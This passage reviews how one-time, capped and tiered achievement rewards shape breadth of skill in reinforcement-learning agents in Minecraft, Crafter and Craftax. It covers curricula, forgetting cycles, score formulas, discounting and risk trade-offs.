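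The curriculum then devotes about 90% of tasks to the roughly 20% of items with the most learning progress. It spreads the remaining tasks over the other items, partly to keep the agent from forgetting them.

With this curriculum, the agent learned to collect 82 items, including every item learned with any of the other methods. Part of the benefit came from practising tasks the agent was beginning to succeed at. Another part came from the items this practice left in its inventory. If the curriculum often sets iron ingots as the task, for example, the agent more often has ingots and may use them to make something new, which earns a bonus.

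### Cycles of forgetting

Kanitscheider and colleagues tested two versions of the curriculum. The one-directional version counted only improvements as learning progress. The two-directional version also counted declines, so it assigned an item more often when the agent was getting worse at collecting it.

The one-directional version repeatedly lost a large share of what the agent had learned. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the cycle as follows:

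1. After learning to find items underground, the agent happens to improve at a surface item, such as saplings.
2. The curriculum asks for saplings more often, so the agent spends more time on the surface.
3. The agent then gets better at other surface items too, and the curriculum asks for those as well.
4. Meanwhile, the agent gets worse at finding underground items. The curriculum ignores the decline because it looks only for improvement.
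5. After 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the agent happens to improve at underground items again. The curriculum returns to them, and the agent quickly recovers its skills.

Only 24 of the items are on the surface, so the number the agent could get fell sharply during each cycle. The fast recovery suggests the network had kept much of what it needed for the underground tasks, even while it was failing them.

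The two-directional version prevented these cycles by assigning underground items again as soon as the agent became worse at them. Occasional practice was enough, so this method is more efficient than choosing tasks at random. Random choice also keeps every skill in use, but many of the tasks involve items the agent already knows well or can't yet learn.

Both versions used the withdrawn bonus, which came back whenever the success rate for an item fell below 0.1. The returning bonus may have helped the agent recover, but it did not prevent the cycles, probably because it was at most 0.25 for the first copy of an underground item, while the curriculum offered 1 for each of a long series of surface items. Restoring the reward for a forgotten skill may therefore not be enough if the tasks keep the agent working on other items.

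### The limits of the comparison

Kanitscheider and colleagues describe the study as "partial work", meaning less complete than something they would submit for peer review. They say it lacks a thorough literature review, comparisons with other methods, and tests that remove one component at a time. They show only one run for each method because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

The paper reports that results varied little between runs. If so, chance is unlikely to explain the increases from 17 to 43 items and from 43 to about 70. The difference between 79 and 82 items is much less certain, and the stronger evidence for the two-directional curriculum is that it avoided the cycles.

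With a 5% threshold, an agent can fail about 19 times out of 20 and still count as having learned an item, so the totals show only how many items it can sometimes collect. Kanitscheider and colleagues predict that a higher threshold would give similar results with enough extra training.

The study provides good evidence that a diminishing bonus is better than none, and that removing it for learned items helps further. It did not test the curriculum without a bonus, so it can't show how much the curriculum would have achieved alone. It also did not compare the halving bonus with one that stops after the first copy or one that repeats in full, so it does not test whether a diminishing reward produces more breadth than a repeating one.

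### Reward lists on the way to a diamond

Most other Minecraft projects that used a list of rewards had the narrower aim of finding a diamond or making something from diamonds. They rewarded the items a player needs along the way.

*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) set one of the earliest lists of rewarded items. Competing teams trained agents with limited experience and many recordings of human players. OpenAI used a different list in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), where an agent first learned from online videos and then practised making a diamond pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues based DreamerV3's rewards on the MineRL list but changed their size. They described DreamerV3 in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2025.

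| Item | Guss and colleagues, first copy only | *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, per copy | Hafner and colleagues, first copy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1/8, up to 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 1/20, up to 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 4 | 1/16, up to 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 1, once | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1, once | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 1/11, up to 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1, once | 1 |
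| Furnace | 32 | 1, once | 1 |
| Coal | None | 2/5, up to 5 | None |
| Torch | None | 1/8, up to 16 | None |
| Iron ore | 64 | 4/3, up to 3 | 1 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 4/3, up to 3 | 1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 4, once | 1 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 8/3, no limit | 1 |
| Diamond pickaxe | None | 8, no limit | None |

The MineRL rewards rise steeply, with the diamond accounting for 1,024 of the 1,571 points for the whole list. An agent that found a diamond in one episode out of ten would gain an average of about 102 points per episode from diamonds, more than the 99 points for all the items up to the stone pickaxe and furnace. The agent can't collect the diamond reward more than once per episode because the episode ends with the first diamond.

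The same competition included a practice task with a repeating reward: the agent earned 1 point for every log until it had 64. A repeating reward makes sense for teaching a single skill, but two standard reinforcement learning algorithms still collected fewer than four logs on average. An agent acting at random collected about as many, while one that copied human players averaged 44.

No team in the 2019 competition obtained a diamond, according to the *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) explains that the organisers kept the task for the next year and again scored agents by adding up milestone rewards.

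### Capped quantities in Video PreTraining

Making a diamond pickaxe takes several copies of many items, so OpenAI worked backwards from the pickaxe to list the materials needed, and rewarded the agent for collecting roughly as many of each as a human player might. For example, the agent needs five logs but could earn rewards for eight, because spare logs are useful as fuel or for making another crafting table.

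OpenAI divided the base value of each type of item by the number of copies that earned a reward, so that items players need in bulk would not dominate the list. Twenty planks were together worth 1 point, the same as a crafting table. If every plank had earned the full reward, they would have been worth 20 points, and the agent might have concentrated on planks instead of making the table. The base value rose for later items, from 1 for wood and stone items to 2 for those that need coal, 4 for those that need iron and 8 for diamond items.

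The agent earned a reward for every diamond and diamond pickaxe, without limit, because OpenAI wanted it to keep mining and crafting after its first success. Repeated rewards do less harm at the end of a list of items, because the agent has already collected or made most of the others by then.

The rewards could still mislead the agent. Once it has made a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down. But this leaves behind the crafting table, which the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe. A better plan is to pick up the table first, even though this earns no immediate reward. Capping the quantities does not solve this problem, because the problem arises from the order in which the agent collects different items.

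An agent that started with no training earned almost nothing from this list. One that had learned from general Minecraft videos mastered everything up to iron ore and furnaces but never learned to smelt an iron ingot, probably because it almost never smelted one by chance. The most successful agent also learned from videos of the early part of the game before it began to practise. It made iron pickaxes in over 80% of ten-minute episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For human players, the figures were 57%, 15% and 12%.

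This success also depended on protecting skills that had not yet earned a reward. OpenAI penalised the agent for moving too far from the policy it had learned from videos, and weakened the penalty as training went on so that the agent could eventually depart from that policy. Without the penalty, the agent learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot the later steps while practising the first ones. A reward that returns in every episode could not have protected these later skills, because the agent had not yet earned any reward for them.

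### Equal rewards in DreamerV3

Hafner and colleagues gave every item on the MineRL list a reward of 1, mainly to make the return easy to interpret. As in Crafter, the return was approximately the number of different items the agent had obtained. They also added 0.01 for each heart of health the agent regained and subtracted 0.01 for each one it lost, but did not test whether this helped.

After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 had an average return of 9.1 out of about 12. The three other algorithms scored 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, and no agent trained with the other algorithms did. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

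This rate is far below the almost 20% in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, but the difference is weak evidence about which list of rewards is better because the experiments differed in other ways. DreamerV3 learned without human data in nine days on a single graphics processor, and its episodes lasted 30 minutes instead of VPT's ten. It also used simpler controls for breaking blocks and crafting. In an early experiment, OpenAI tried rewards that did not increase for later items, but it also changed other settings. A proper test would train the same agent with each list.

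The lists also reward breadth less than Simon Says does. Guss and colleagues counted 371 items in Minecraft's hierarchy, and only 12 were on their list. All 12 lead to a diamond, so an agent could earn every reward without farming, building a house or making a bed. In these projects, rewarding each item only once was useful mainly because it gave the agent a series of smaller goals on the way to a distant one.

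### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

Newer Minecraft agents depend less on a list of item rewards. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) describes two approaches. Some agents learn from recordings of human play to turn what they see directly into actions. Others draw on the knowledge in a language model, often one that can also interpret images, to explore and acquire skills.

Voyager, from 2023, is an early example of the second approach. Hafner and colleagues note that it obtained items about as advanced as those DreamerV3 reached. It did this using a scripting tool designed for Minecraft, which provides ready-made high-level actions.

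*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing Minecraft during training. It learned a model of the game from recorded data and then practised inside that model. The model's flaws include a short memory and unreliable predictions about the inventory, both of which would make it harder to keep track of what the agent has already collected. Automatically finding goals that break up a long task remains future work.

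Copying people has limits too, and some researchers are combining it with reinforcement learning again. *GROW* (2026) reports that most agents built on models that process images and language still rely heavily on imitation, and presents a reinforcement learning method for training them. It also describes STEVE-1, which extended *Video PreTraining* to accept short written tasks from users, and ROCKET-3, which used reinforcement learning to explore unfamiliar surroundings better. A user can give an agent that follows written instructions a different task each time, much as Simon Says did with its 107 items. What the agent can do then depends largely on what people did in the recordings and which tasks its designers chose for further training.

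## How broad the trained agents become

In the Minecraft experiment, an item counted as learned if the agent succeeded in more than 5% of its attempts, so a different threshold could have changed the number of learned items. Crafter's score doesn't use a threshold because it combines the success rates of all 22 achievements.

### The Crafter score

For N achievements, where sᵢ is the success rate of achievement i in percent, Hafner defines the score as

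S = exp( (1/N) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1.

This is a geometric mean, which multiplies N numbers and takes the Nth root instead of adding them and dividing by N. Adding 1 to every rate stops a single zero from making the whole score zero, and subtracting 1 at the end reverses the shift. With only two achievements, the formula gives the following:

| Success rates | Ordinary average | Score |
|---|---|---|
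| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | about 31% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | about 9% |

The same applies to the two agents described earlier, which each unlock 11 of the 22 achievements on average. The agent that completes each achievement in half of its episodes scores 50%, while the agent that always completes the same 11 scores about 9%.

Agents in Crafter train on the sum of rewards, not on this score, and the improvement that most increases one may not most increase the other. Suppose an agent with a score of 10% could raise its success rate either for wood from 90% to 95% or for diamonds from 0% to 1%. The wood improvement would add 0.05 to its expected return, and the diamond improvement only 0.01. But the diamond improvement would add about 0.35 points to the score, and the wood improvement less than 0.03. Hafner warns that an agent with limited capacity may therefore perfect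 easy tasks and ignore hard ones.

The score also depends on how quickly an agent learns, because it counts every episode in the one million training steps that Hafner's rules allow, including the early ones. But he calculated the return from only the last 100,000 steps.

### The 2021 results

Hafner trained three agents with the achievement reward and two without it, ten times each. Those with the reward included DreamerV2 and Rainbow. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, learns a model of the game and practises inside it, while Rainbow learns to estimate the value of each action. The two without the reward were RND, which looks for unfamiliar images, and Plan2Explore, which uses DreamerV2's design and settings and looks for situations whose outcomes it can't yet predict. For comparison, five human experts played 100 episodes after reading the instructions and practising for up to several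 hours.

The last column of the table gives the size of each player's *repertoire*, the set of achievements it completes at or above a given success rate, here 10%.

| Player | Achievement reward | Score | Return | Repertoire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | None | 50.5% | 14.3 | 21 |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | 10.0% | 9.0 | 13 |
| PPO | Yes | 4.6% | 4.2 | 9 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 4.3% | 5.0 | 8 |
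| Plan2Explore | No | 2.1% | 2.1 | 6 |
| RND | No | 2.0% | 0.7 | 5 |
| Random actions | No | 1.6% | 2.1 | 4 |

The fairest comparison is between DreamerV2 and Plan2Explore because they share most of their design. DreamerV2, which trained with the reward, collected stone in 42.7% of episodes, while Plan2Explore, which trained without it, collected stone in 0.5%. DreamerV2 defeated a zombie in 53.1% of episodes and Plan2Explore in 0.2%.

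Within one million training steps, no agent collected iron or a diamond, or made an iron pickaxe or sword. DreamerV2 made stone tools in only 0.2 to 0.3% of episodes and ate a ripe plant in 0.1%. The other agents never ate one. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it made iron tools on isolated occasions.

The human experts found these achievements hard too. They collected a diamond in 12% of the 100 episodes, ate a ripe plant in 8%, and completed the whole list in 5%.

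Return and score rank some players differently. RND had a lower return than random actions but a higher score, mainly because it more often drank water, placed a table and made wooden tools. But it woke up after sleeping in only 7.8% of episodes, compared with 93.6% for random actions.

### One million steps

Later researchers have used very different amounts of training. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a person plays about five steps per second. At that speed, one million steps take about 56 hours and one billion take more than six years. An agent trained for one million steps has to learn from few examples, while training for one billion shows what an agent can eventually learn when experience is plentiful.

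At one million steps, Moon and colleagues' achievement distillation had raised the score to 21.8% by 2023. More recent figures come from Wizwand's *Environment Interaction on Craftax 1M environment interactions classic* (2026), a page on a website that collects published results. It covers Craftax-Classic, the fast reimplementation of Crafter, and gives the return as a percentage of 22:

| Player | Return | Score |
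|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 53.2% | 14.5% |
| Dedieu and colleagues' agent (2025) | 67.4% | 27.9% |
| ITC (May 2026) | 72.5% | 35.6% |
| Human experts | 65% | 50.5% |

ITC has a higher return than the human experts, at about 15.9 achievements per episode compared with 14.3, but its score is much lower. This is probably because it earns more of its return from achievements it completes almost every time, and because Hafner's rules include an agent's first attempts in the score, while the experts had practised before being recorded. The comparison is approximate because Wizwand's figures are second-hand and the human figures match Hafner's results from the original game.

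Some researchers use a budget in between. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), for example, compares agents after 10 million steps, so its scores belong in neither group.

### One billion steps and more

Matthews and colleagues made Craftax-Classic about 250 times as fast as the original by running both the game and the training on a graphics processor. A plain PPO agent then trained for one billion steps in 51 minutes and reached about 90% of the maximum return. In ten runs with a recurrent version of PPO, the agents collected a diamond fairly often and ate a ripe plant very rarely, but they reliably completed every other achievement.

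These two achievements remain the hardest even with more experience. After 10 billion steps, Naderi and colleagues' agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 test episodes. After 100 billion steps, it completed both achievements far more often than the human experts. If it completed the other 20 achievements every time, its Crafter score would be about 93%. But it had trained for the equivalent of more than 600 years of human play, and that score would measure only the final version of the agent.

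*SCALAR* (2026) reports similar results for other agents, with most of its comparison methods collecting a diamond in 35 to 40% of episodes. Every Craftax-Classic map contains at least one diamond, so these agents could in principle do better.

Agents have also improved without the achievement reward. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that learned in Craftax-Classic from an exploration bonus alone. It completed more achievements than agents trained with RND or E3B, measured by the sum of success rates across achievements. Breadth can therefore come from sources other than a designer's list, though this experiment was not designed to show that a bonus can replace the list.

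### Craftax

Because agents had nearly completed Crafter's list, Matthews and colleagues also built a harder game, Craftax. It has 65 achievements, 43 actions instead of Crafter's 17, and nine floors connected by ladders. The floors range from an overworld much like Crafter's to a graveyard with a final boss. There are 19 kinds of creature, and some require particular weapons or spells. Potion effects change every episode, so an agent has to rediscover them. One of the designers, with unlimited time to think about each move, needed about five hours of play before completing every achievement in one game.

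The achievement rewards are still one-time rewards within each episode, but their size depends on difficulty. In early tests with equal rewards, agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died soon after entering. Matthews and colleagues therefore divided the achievements into four tiers and trained agents for one billion steps, with ten runs for each method:

| Tier | Reward for each achievement | Result |
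|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | PPO mastered most of them quickly, with or without memory |
| Intermediate | 3 | Some progress, more with memory |
| Advanced | 5 | No progress |
| Very advanced | 8 | No progress |

The rewards add up to 226. All the agents entered the first dungeon floor fairly often, the agent with memory most often, but they very rarely reached the second floor, which requires killing eight orcs on the first. Training the agent with memory for 10 billion steps barely improved its return, and it still did not reach the second floor.

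Matthews and colleagues also tried adding an exploration bonus (RND, E3B or ICM) to the achievement reward. ICM rewards events that the agent's own model of the game predicts poorly. None of the three bonuses improved the return, and E3B lowered it significantly. They suggest that the achievement rewards are frequent enough for an agent to learn without a bonus, so a bonus may only distract it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results from the path game described earlier, in which a bonus usually lowered the success rate once the agent earned rewards for progress.

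The bonus still affected which achievements the agents completed. The E3B agents ate ripe plants more often than any of the others, despite their lower total. Comparing agents only by return can miss such differences.

Agents may still need encouragement to explore. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) compared agents in Craftax with and without an *entropy bonus*, a common addition to the training objective that keeps an agent's choice of actions varied. RND did worse without it. The paper's own method, RePPO, uses neither an entropy bonus nor a novelty bonus, but it did about as well as methods that use them and better than PPO without them.

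Choosing which worlds agents train in helped a little. One method, which repeats worlds where an agent still seems to have much to gain, did significantly better than training in random worlds. Another created new worlds by swapping pieces of existing ones. Agents trained this way collected diamonds in over 30% of the worlds the method selected for training but in only 7% of ordinary ones, probably because the altered worlds were easier.

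After only one million steps, Matthews and colleagues' agents all performed about equally and had learned little beyond the basic achievements. Wizwand's *Reinforcement Learning on Craftax 1M environment interactions latest* (2026) lists a best return of 7.09% as of May 2026, or about 16 of the 226 points. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best known agent, with more training, averaged 18%, or about 41 points.

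### A program that reaches the last floor

The agent that has gone furthest into Craftax is a computer program, not a neural network trained on rewards. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had coding agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write and repeatedly revise the program. The finished program chooses its actions without calling a language model. In 2,048 new worlds, it reached the last floor in 50.49% of episodes and defeated the final boss in 28%.

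The achievement reward guided only the first four rounds of revision. The average return rose from 56 to 84, about 37% of the maximum if this version of the game uses the original rewards. It then stopped improving for six rounds, even though the coding agents were now trying to get the program to deeper floors. Progress resumed when Gallego gave them more detailed feedback:

| Feedback to the coding agents | Episodes that reached the last floor |
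|---|---|
| Return, and later the deepest floor, over whole episodes | 0.29% |
| How often the program gets from each floor to the next | 10.45% |
| How often it reaches the last floor from games saved along the way | 15.09% |
| The same, for behaviours that extend over several floors | 30.18% |
| The same, plus checks of the program's estimates of hidden facts about the game | 50.49% |

The second kind of feedback helped, but changes that made the program more likely to reach the next floor tended to make it less likely to reach the last one. Gallego illustrates the problem with two ways of completing a subgoal. One succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player so weak that only 20% of those successes lead to the final goal, for an overall chance of 18%. The other succeeds 80% of the time but leaves the player well supplied, for an overall chance of 40%. The same problem applies to a list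 of achievements, since a reward for the next item doesn't directly measure how well prepared the player is for later ones.

The program shows that an automated player can get through all of Craftax's floors, but it isn't evidence that one-time rewards train agents to do so. The coding agents could read the game's source code and restart from saved games, which the agents in the 2024 tests could not do. A program can also reach the last floor without completing all 65 achievements, so reaching it measures depth rather than breadth.

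In a further experiment, Gallego separated the program's general skills from its plan for reaching the last floor. The coding agents then wrote a translator that turns a new task into a new plan. A task might be, for example, to collect six pieces of coal and keep at least two on the way to another floor. They developed the translator on short tasks, but it also worked on longer ones without changes. This is closer to the breadth required in Simon Says, where the agent had to fetch whichever item it was asked for.

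### Children, adults and agents

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* compared how people and agents explore Crafter. The researchers analysed how 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played the game. Everyone watched a short video about the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes. The players saw no score and had no assigned goal. To make the game easier to learn, the researchers lengthened the days and removed five of the most advanced actions.

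They also trained three kinds of agent for one million steps, 13 times each. One received the usual one-time achievement reward. The other two received only a bonus, either for reaching unfamiliar situations or for visiting a wide variety of them. A fourth agent acted at random. Five measures covered different aspects of exploration:

- the average share of achievements unlocked per episode
- the average share of the map visited per episode
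- the share of achievements unlocked at least once over all episodes
- breadth, which counts achievements level by level and stops at the first level the player has not completed
- depth, which depends on the most advanced achievement the player reached

Adults did better than the two bonus agents on all five measures, and better than the children on all but breadth. The agent with the achievement reward beat the bonus agents on most measures and matched the adults on achievements per episode. That measure was the closest to its reward, whereas the people had to work out for themselves what was worth doing.

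Agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. This roughly matches the set-up, in which a person takes about 6,000 steps in 20 minutes and the agents had a million. The gap reflects prior knowledge as well as learning speed. Of the children, 77% had played Minecraft before, as had 54% of the adults, and even newcomers know what trees, water and pickaxes are for, whereas the agents had to learn all of this from the game.

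The children with more breadth also tended to have more depth. There was no significant link among the adults, and some skilled players built on what they had already achieved while others tried many different things. People who encountered more varied situations, or gained more influence over what happened next, generally unlocked more achievements. The amount of new information they gathered per step made no clear difference, perhaps because a player can gather plenty by trying actions that have no effect.

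Some players also talked to themselves. Among ten children who did so often enough to analyse, those who voiced more goals, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per episode. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the sample was small.

### Language models that write their own skills

A language model can bring some of this prior knowledge to the game. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a text version of Crafter. The instructions listed all 22 achievements. After each agent played 200 training episodes of up to 2,000 steps, the researchers measured the share of achievements it unlocked in 30 test episodes.

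The SpeedRunner method lets the model call short programs that carry out a series of actions, such as walking to a visible tree. After every ten episodes, a coding agent searches the records for recurring problems and rewrites the programs. In Crafter, the program for travelling to a resource often failed because the resource was not in view, so the coding agent added one that searches nearby first.

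SpeedRunner did best, but every method stayed below 30%, or fewer than seven achievements per episode. DreamerV2's return of 9.0 in 2021 corresponds to about 41%. These percentages are based on the average number of achievements, so they aren't comparable with the Crafter score. Unlike DreamerV2, Huang and colleagues' agents received text instead of images, played shorter episodes and trained for at most 400,000 steps.

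SpeedRunner leads in Crafter partly because the records or program collections of three competing methods grew too long for the model to read, after which those methods stopped improving. One of them, an adapted version of Voyager, ended up with an average of 1,077 programs, while SpeedRunner had 22 that often called one another. In tests of SpeedRunner and two other methods with different numbers of zombies, only SpeedRunner always did better than a model without any learning.

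With a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, SpeedRunner did worse than a method that only kept written advice. SpeedRunner had come to use its programs for so many decisions that it called the model 94% less often than at the start of training. Huang and colleagues think this made it too rigid for a game in which a zombie can appear at any moment.

Huang and colleagues could not afford to test the largest models, so their results don't show the best that language models can do in Crafter. They also did not let agents replay an episode, whereas Gallego's coding agents could return to saved games any number of times.

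Language models can also write rewards instead of programs that act. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) defines each skill in Craftax with a short program that specifies its reward. In a crafting test, its agent made an iron pickaxe in 75.8% of attempts, compared with 33.3% for a language model that chose actions directly. The 33.3% figure is very uncertain, with a range of 0 to 66.7%. Across all steps of the test, the agent scored 66.5% and the language model 10.8%, using a geometric mean like Crafter's.

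### One-time against repeating rewards

These results show that agents trained on one-time rewards can become broad, at least in Crafter. None of the experiments described so far shows that the one-time rule causes this breadth. That would require training the same agent in the same game with one-time and with repeating rewards, then comparing how many achievements it learns.

Hafner's comparison comes closest to measuring breadth, because it covers all 22 achievements. But the agents trained without the reward lacked both the one-time rule and any information about which achievements were on the list. They could have learned that stone and iron were valuable from a repeating reward too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the one-time rule. Kanitscheider and colleagues compared a halving bonus with no bonus, which doesn't isolate the effect of halving either. Prajapat and colleagues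 compared one-time with repeating rewards, but mostly on tasks where agents had to cover an area.

*CLAW* (2026) trained one set of agents in Crafter to collect a single piece of wood and another to collect as much wood as possible. These agents produced example videos for a different method, and the evaluation covered only wood, so it can't show whether either task led to a wider range of skills.

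The missing experiment would be easy to run, because a billion steps in Craftax-Classic take less than an hour on one graphics processor and the change to the reward rule is small. Under a repeating rule, an agent beside a lake could earn a point on almost every step by drinking, so it would probably do little else except stay alive. Comparing the one-time reward with a capped or halving reward would be more informative, because the worked example with wood, a table and iron suggests that these rules also favour breadth. This comparison could show whether stopping the reward after the first success has any advantage over reducing it.

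## Rewards that agents ignore

Even agents with broad skills leave some one-time rewards uncollected. After a billion training steps, Naderi and colleagues' agent made a stone pickaxe in almost every episode but still rarely ate a ripe plant, which earns the same reward.

An agent may ignore a reward because collecting it takes so long or carries so much risk that the expected discounted return would fall. Ignoring it is then the right choice for the return that training maximises, but it may not be what the designer wanted. To change the agent's behaviour, the designer has to change the rewards, the discount factor or the game. An agent may also ignore a reward that is worth collecting because it hasn't learned how to collect it. In that case it needs more or better experience, and a larger reward may do nothing. Success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

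### Distant rewards

The discount factor determines how much a reward of 1 is worth to the agent in advance:

| Steps until the reward | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.67 |

In Crafter, a diamond 400 steps away has a present value of 0.018. An agent with nothing else to gain or lose would still do better by collecting it, but losing one health point immediately reduces its reward by 0.1, more than five times the diamond's present value.

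This helps explain why Naderi and colleagues' agent so often walked into lava with a diamond still to find. The reward for a distant diamond could not make up for the health the agent was about to lose. The penalty of 2 for dying gave the agent a reason to stay alive. Dying at once subtracts the full 2 points, while dying 300 steps later subtracts only about 0.1 after discounting. The agent therefore gains about 1.9 by surviving those 300 steps, and it can use the time to look for diamonds or wait for a plant to ripen.

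Raising the discount factor may not solve this problem. Matthews and colleagues tried five values between 0.98 and 0.9995 in Craftax and settled on 0.99, though this is weak evidence because they ran each setting only once, for a billion steps. A higher discount factor also makes learning noisier. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the period whose rewards dominate the return from roughly the next 100 steps to the next 1,000, so the estimated value of each action depends on many more unrelated events.

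### Learning to wait

Eating a ripe plant is the clearest case of a distant reward in Crafter. According to *CrafterDojo*, a sapling needs 300 steps to ripen, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the meal is worth about 0.05 when the agent plants it. The agent can wall the sapling in with stones, collect other rewards and come back, but then it has to remember where the plant is. Naderi and colleagues' agent had no memory, and its observation showed only whether a plant was ripe, so it couldn't tell a sapling ten steps from ripening from one it had just planted.

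The learning algorithm adds another difficulty. When PPO estimates an action's advantage, it weights an unexpected reward k steps later by (γλ)^k, where λ is a second setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, the values in both their experiment and Matthews and colleagues', this weight falls below 0.01 after 20 steps, so planting a sapling gets almost no direct credit for a meal 300 steps later. The value network first has to learn to predict high returns when a plant is ripe, then in the steps just before, and so on back to the planting.

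After 100 million steps, the agent planted a sapling in 97.4% of episodes but never ate a ripe plant. It eventually learned to eat one in about half of episodes. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same throughout, so ignoring ripe plants early on looks like a failure to learn. But the agent also got better at staying alive, which may have made waiting for a plant to ripen more worthwhile.

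People also find the reward for eating a plant hard to earn. The human experts in Hafner's study collected a sapling in 67% of their games but planted one in only 24%, so in most games they never had a plant to eat.

Practice can make an agent worse at waiting. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) describes a game called Flower, in which flowers are worth more once they have grown. An untrained agent collects them slowly, so they have time to mature. As the agent gets faster, it picks them earlier and earns less for each. It comes to expect the lower reward and loses track of the higher one it got when it was slow. It therefore fails to learn the best strategy, which is to wait until the flowers are fully grown and then collect them all.

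### Dangerous rewards

Suppose an agent could attempt something that earns a reward R with probability p and otherwise kills it. If it stays safe, it expects to earn V over the rest of the episode. If the attempt succeeds, it gets R and can still earn V. If the attempt fails, it gets nothing more. Leaving discounting aside, the attempt is worth making only if

p(R + V) > V, or equivalently pR > (1 − p)V.

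With p = 0.3 and V = 2, a reward of 1 gives 0.3 on the left and 1.4 on the right, so the agent should refuse. A reward of 5 gives 1.5 on the left, just enough to accept. The table compares four rewards when staying safe earns 2:

| Reward for success | Expected total from an attempt with p = 0.3 | Chance of success needed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | More than 67% |
| 3 | 1.5 | More than 40% |
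| 5 | 2.1 | More than 29% |
| 8 | 3.0 | More than 20% |

Penalties for damage make the agent more cautious. If the agent also loses nine health points in a failed attempt, at a penalty of 0.1 each, the reward has to exceed about 6.8 for the attempt to be worthwhile.

When the agent can earn each reward only once, V shrinks as it collects the safe ones. Once nothing safe remains, even a small chance of earning 1 point is worth taking, so a sensible agent takes the safe rewards first and the risks later. If rewards repeat, V stays high as long as the agent has time left. Withdrawing the bonus in the Minecraft item-collecting experiment also lowers V, because the agent stops earning rewards for items it can already get.

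The chance of success, p, depends on practice. An agent that fights often might raise p from 30% to 90%, which would make a reward of 1 well worth the risk. But an agent that always refuses to fight gets no practice, so it may never learn a much better policy, even though each refusal is sensible given its current skill. A larger reward can help by making the agent fight often enough to improve.

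### Rewards the agent never reaches

A larger reward makes no difference if the agent never receives it. Suppose an agent trains for a billion steps, split into 2 million episodes of 500 steps. If it has a 1 in 10 million chance of reaching an accomplishment by accident in each episode, it has about an 18% chance of reaching it at least once during training. In the other 82% of training runs, a reward of 8 has the same effect as a reward of 1. Ignoring the reward in those runs is always a failure to learn, because the agent has no experience on which to base a choice.

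The rules of the game affect how rare an accomplishment is. Naderi and colleagues' agent defeated a zombie in 92.3% of episodes after 10 million steps. In Zhou and Garg's modified Crafter, where defeating a zombie required better weapons, an ordinary agent had not learned to defeat one after a billion steps. The experiments used different learning algorithms, so the weapon rule may not account for the whole difference.

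More training helps if the agent already succeeds occasionally. Naderi and colleagues' agent rarely ate a ripe plant in its first billion steps, but it played so many episodes that it still had many successes to learn from. In Craftax, agents reached the second dungeon floor so rarely that ten times as much training didn't teach them to get there. The return rose faster near the end of both the one-billion-step and 10-billion-step runs, at about the same level in each. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to their schedule for gradually shrinking the changes made to the network, so it doesn't suggest that the agents were about to improve sharply.

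A designer can instead divide a rare accomplishment into steps that the agent can reach. In *CODE-SHARP*, the skill of crafting arrows requires wood, stone and a nearby crafting table to start. For each condition, the program specifies another skill that meets it. The agent can then practise the last step from a position where success is likely, instead of completing the whole chain by chance.

### Craftax's reward tiers

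Matthews and colleagues introduced Craftax's reward tiers because agents that earned 1 point for every achievement learned to avoid the dungeons. This case differs slightly from the earlier calculation, because Craftax gives a reward for entering the dungeon, before any fight. If the agent then survives with probability p, entering is worthwhile when

R + pV > V, or equivalently R > (1 − p)V.

With p = 0.3 and V = 2, an agent should accept a reward only if it exceeds 1.4. It should therefore refuse a reward of 1 and accept a reward of 3, the reward for entering the dungeon in the final version.

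The designers give the number of achievements as 65, but their list has 67 entries, which add up to the stated maximum of 226 points:

| Tier | Number | Reward for each | Total points | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 25 | 11% |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 54 | 24% |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 75 | 33% |
| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 72 | 32% |

The agents visited the first dungeon floor fairly often, which is consistent with the calculation. But Matthews and colleagues give no figures for the version with equal rewards, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

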